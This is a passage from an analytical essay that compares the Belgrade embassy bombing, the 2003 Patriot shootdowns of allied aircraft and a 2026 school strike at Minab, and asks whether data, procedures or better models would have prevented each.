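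### An embassy at the wrong address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

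The CIA had the correct street address for the arms agency's headquarters but not its position on the map. An officer estimated the position from house numbers on parallel streets, which is a reasonable way to find a building on foot but too imprecise for aiming a bomb. Number 40 may be 400 metres from the corner on one street but only 250 metres from the corner on the next, where the plots are narrower. The officer's estimate placed the headquarters at the embassy's location.

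Reviewers then checked the target against military and intelligence databases, but these did not contain the location the embassy had moved to in 1996. Because they all lacked it, checking more of them added no protection. Tenet also said that satellite images of the building showed no flags, seals or other signs of an embassy.

An intelligence officer questioned the target before the attack, and an analyst noticed the changes at Minab. In both cases, the relevant information did not reach anyone who could act on it in time.

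China rejected Tenet's explanation and has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If his account is accurate, either a reliable way of locating the address or a correct database entry for the embassy would probably have prevented the strike. The CIA did not use an AI model to choose the target, but a modern model given the same maps, databases and images would have had almost no evidence that the building was an embassy.

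By contrast, the Associated Press found that the school in Minab had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). A model or person with a recent image would have had a real chance of recognising it.

### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British military board of inquiry found several causes.

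The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to use, so they also fit the Tornado's flight path.

The battery also sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no valid reply, and the board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode. It was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew knew less than usual about the surrounding air traffic.

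The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they believed a missile was coming towards them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later examined the Patriot's performance in the war and criticised the unreliable identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and the largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software.

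A simple calculation shows how ordinary faults can combine. If the faults are independent:

chance of a shootdown = chance of a wrong classification × chance that identification fails × chance that the crew fires

Suppose the computer misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, identification fails for one in 50, and the crew fires in half of the cases where both faults occur. The chance of firing on a friendly aircraft is then one in 100,000 each time one is tracked. If the batteries together track friendly aircraft 200,000 times, the expected number of shootdowns is two, even though each fault by itself may have seemed tolerable. Halving either the classifier's mistakes or the identification equipment's failures would halve that number. The real faults were not independent, because a crew that receives no reply from an aircraft has more reason to believe the computer's classification.

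### Which change would have been enough?

In each case, investigators and reporters found several faults. In hindsight, correcting almost any of them looks like a solution, so a stricter test is to ask which change would probably have prevented the deaths if everything else had stayed the same. A "better model" here means one that makes fewer errors on the same data.

| Case | One change that would probably have been enough | Would a better model have been enough? |
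|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | A corrected record, or a careful look at a recent image before approval | Probably not, unless a model had already misread a recent image |
| Belgrade, 1999 | The embassy's correct location in the databases, or a reliable way to locate the intended target | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Narrower missile rules, working identification or a longer wait | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Correct classification, or a reliable check on it before firing | Probably |

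The Minab strike is the hardest of the four to judge because the Pentagon has published so little about it. The obvious remedy, connecting the analyst's system to the main database, might not have been enough, since the Los Angeles Times reported that several later reviews of the building also left the record unchanged. Someone must also have the time and the duty to act on the information the connection delivers.

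Heeding the warnings would have prevented the strike if it had led to a new check or kept the site off the first day's list. Checking a recent image of every fixed site would have been a lot of work, but possible. At 20 minutes each, 600 such sites would take 200 hours, which 25 people could do in one eight-hour day. Some analysts would still have missed a school, as Semafor's sources say had happened before. But this school's painted walls and football pitch should have made it easier to recognise than most.

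A more accurate model for ranking targets would have made little difference. If it had received a record describing the site as a "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" during a campaign against the Guard's navy, it would have correctly ranked the site highly. A model that compared the record with a new photograph could have caught the mistake, but it would have needed different data and a different task. If investigators find that Maven already had the photograph and that a model labelled the building as military, then a better model could have made a difference.

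The Tornado case is the clearest exception to the idea that data and procedures matter more than the model. The Patriot's classifier used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but like many modern models, it took in sensor data and returned a label. With narrower rules, it would probably have returned a different label from the same radar data. Better identification equipment might also have saved the crew, so the case shows only that improving the classifier could have been enough, not that the classifier mattered more than the other parts.

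### Three disasters don't give a failure rate

The share of the first day's 1,000 targets that were wrong could be higher than the 0.1% implied by counting only the school. The strike on the school is widely known because so many children died there. If a missile hit an empty warehouse that the database listed as a barracks, there may have been no deaths, no reporters and no investigation. If 20 of the 1,000 targets were wrong and only one of these mistakes killed more than 50 people, a count based on news coverage could easily miss the other 19.

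There are already signs that more than one strike was a mistake. The UN mission raised concerns about another US attack on the same day, and the Associated Press found civilian features at other targets. Neither finding is enough to determine how many of the strikes were mistakes.

Studying only disasters also distorts the search for causes. If 700 of the 1,000 records carried a warning about old data, commanders would have ignored it hundreds of times without any known disaster. That would help explain why they ignored it at Minab, though it wouldn't excuse them. To measure how much an old record raises the risk, investigators would need to compare strikes based on old records with strikes based on new ones, including strikes that nobody complained about.

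The cases here are also not a random sample of causes. Belgrade and Minab are famous partly because anyone could understand the mistakes afterwards by looking at a map or a photograph. If a model mistakes one truck for another on an empty road, there may be nothing for a journalist to photograph. Famous cases therefore provide little evidence about whether model errors of this kind are rarer than database errors or far more common.
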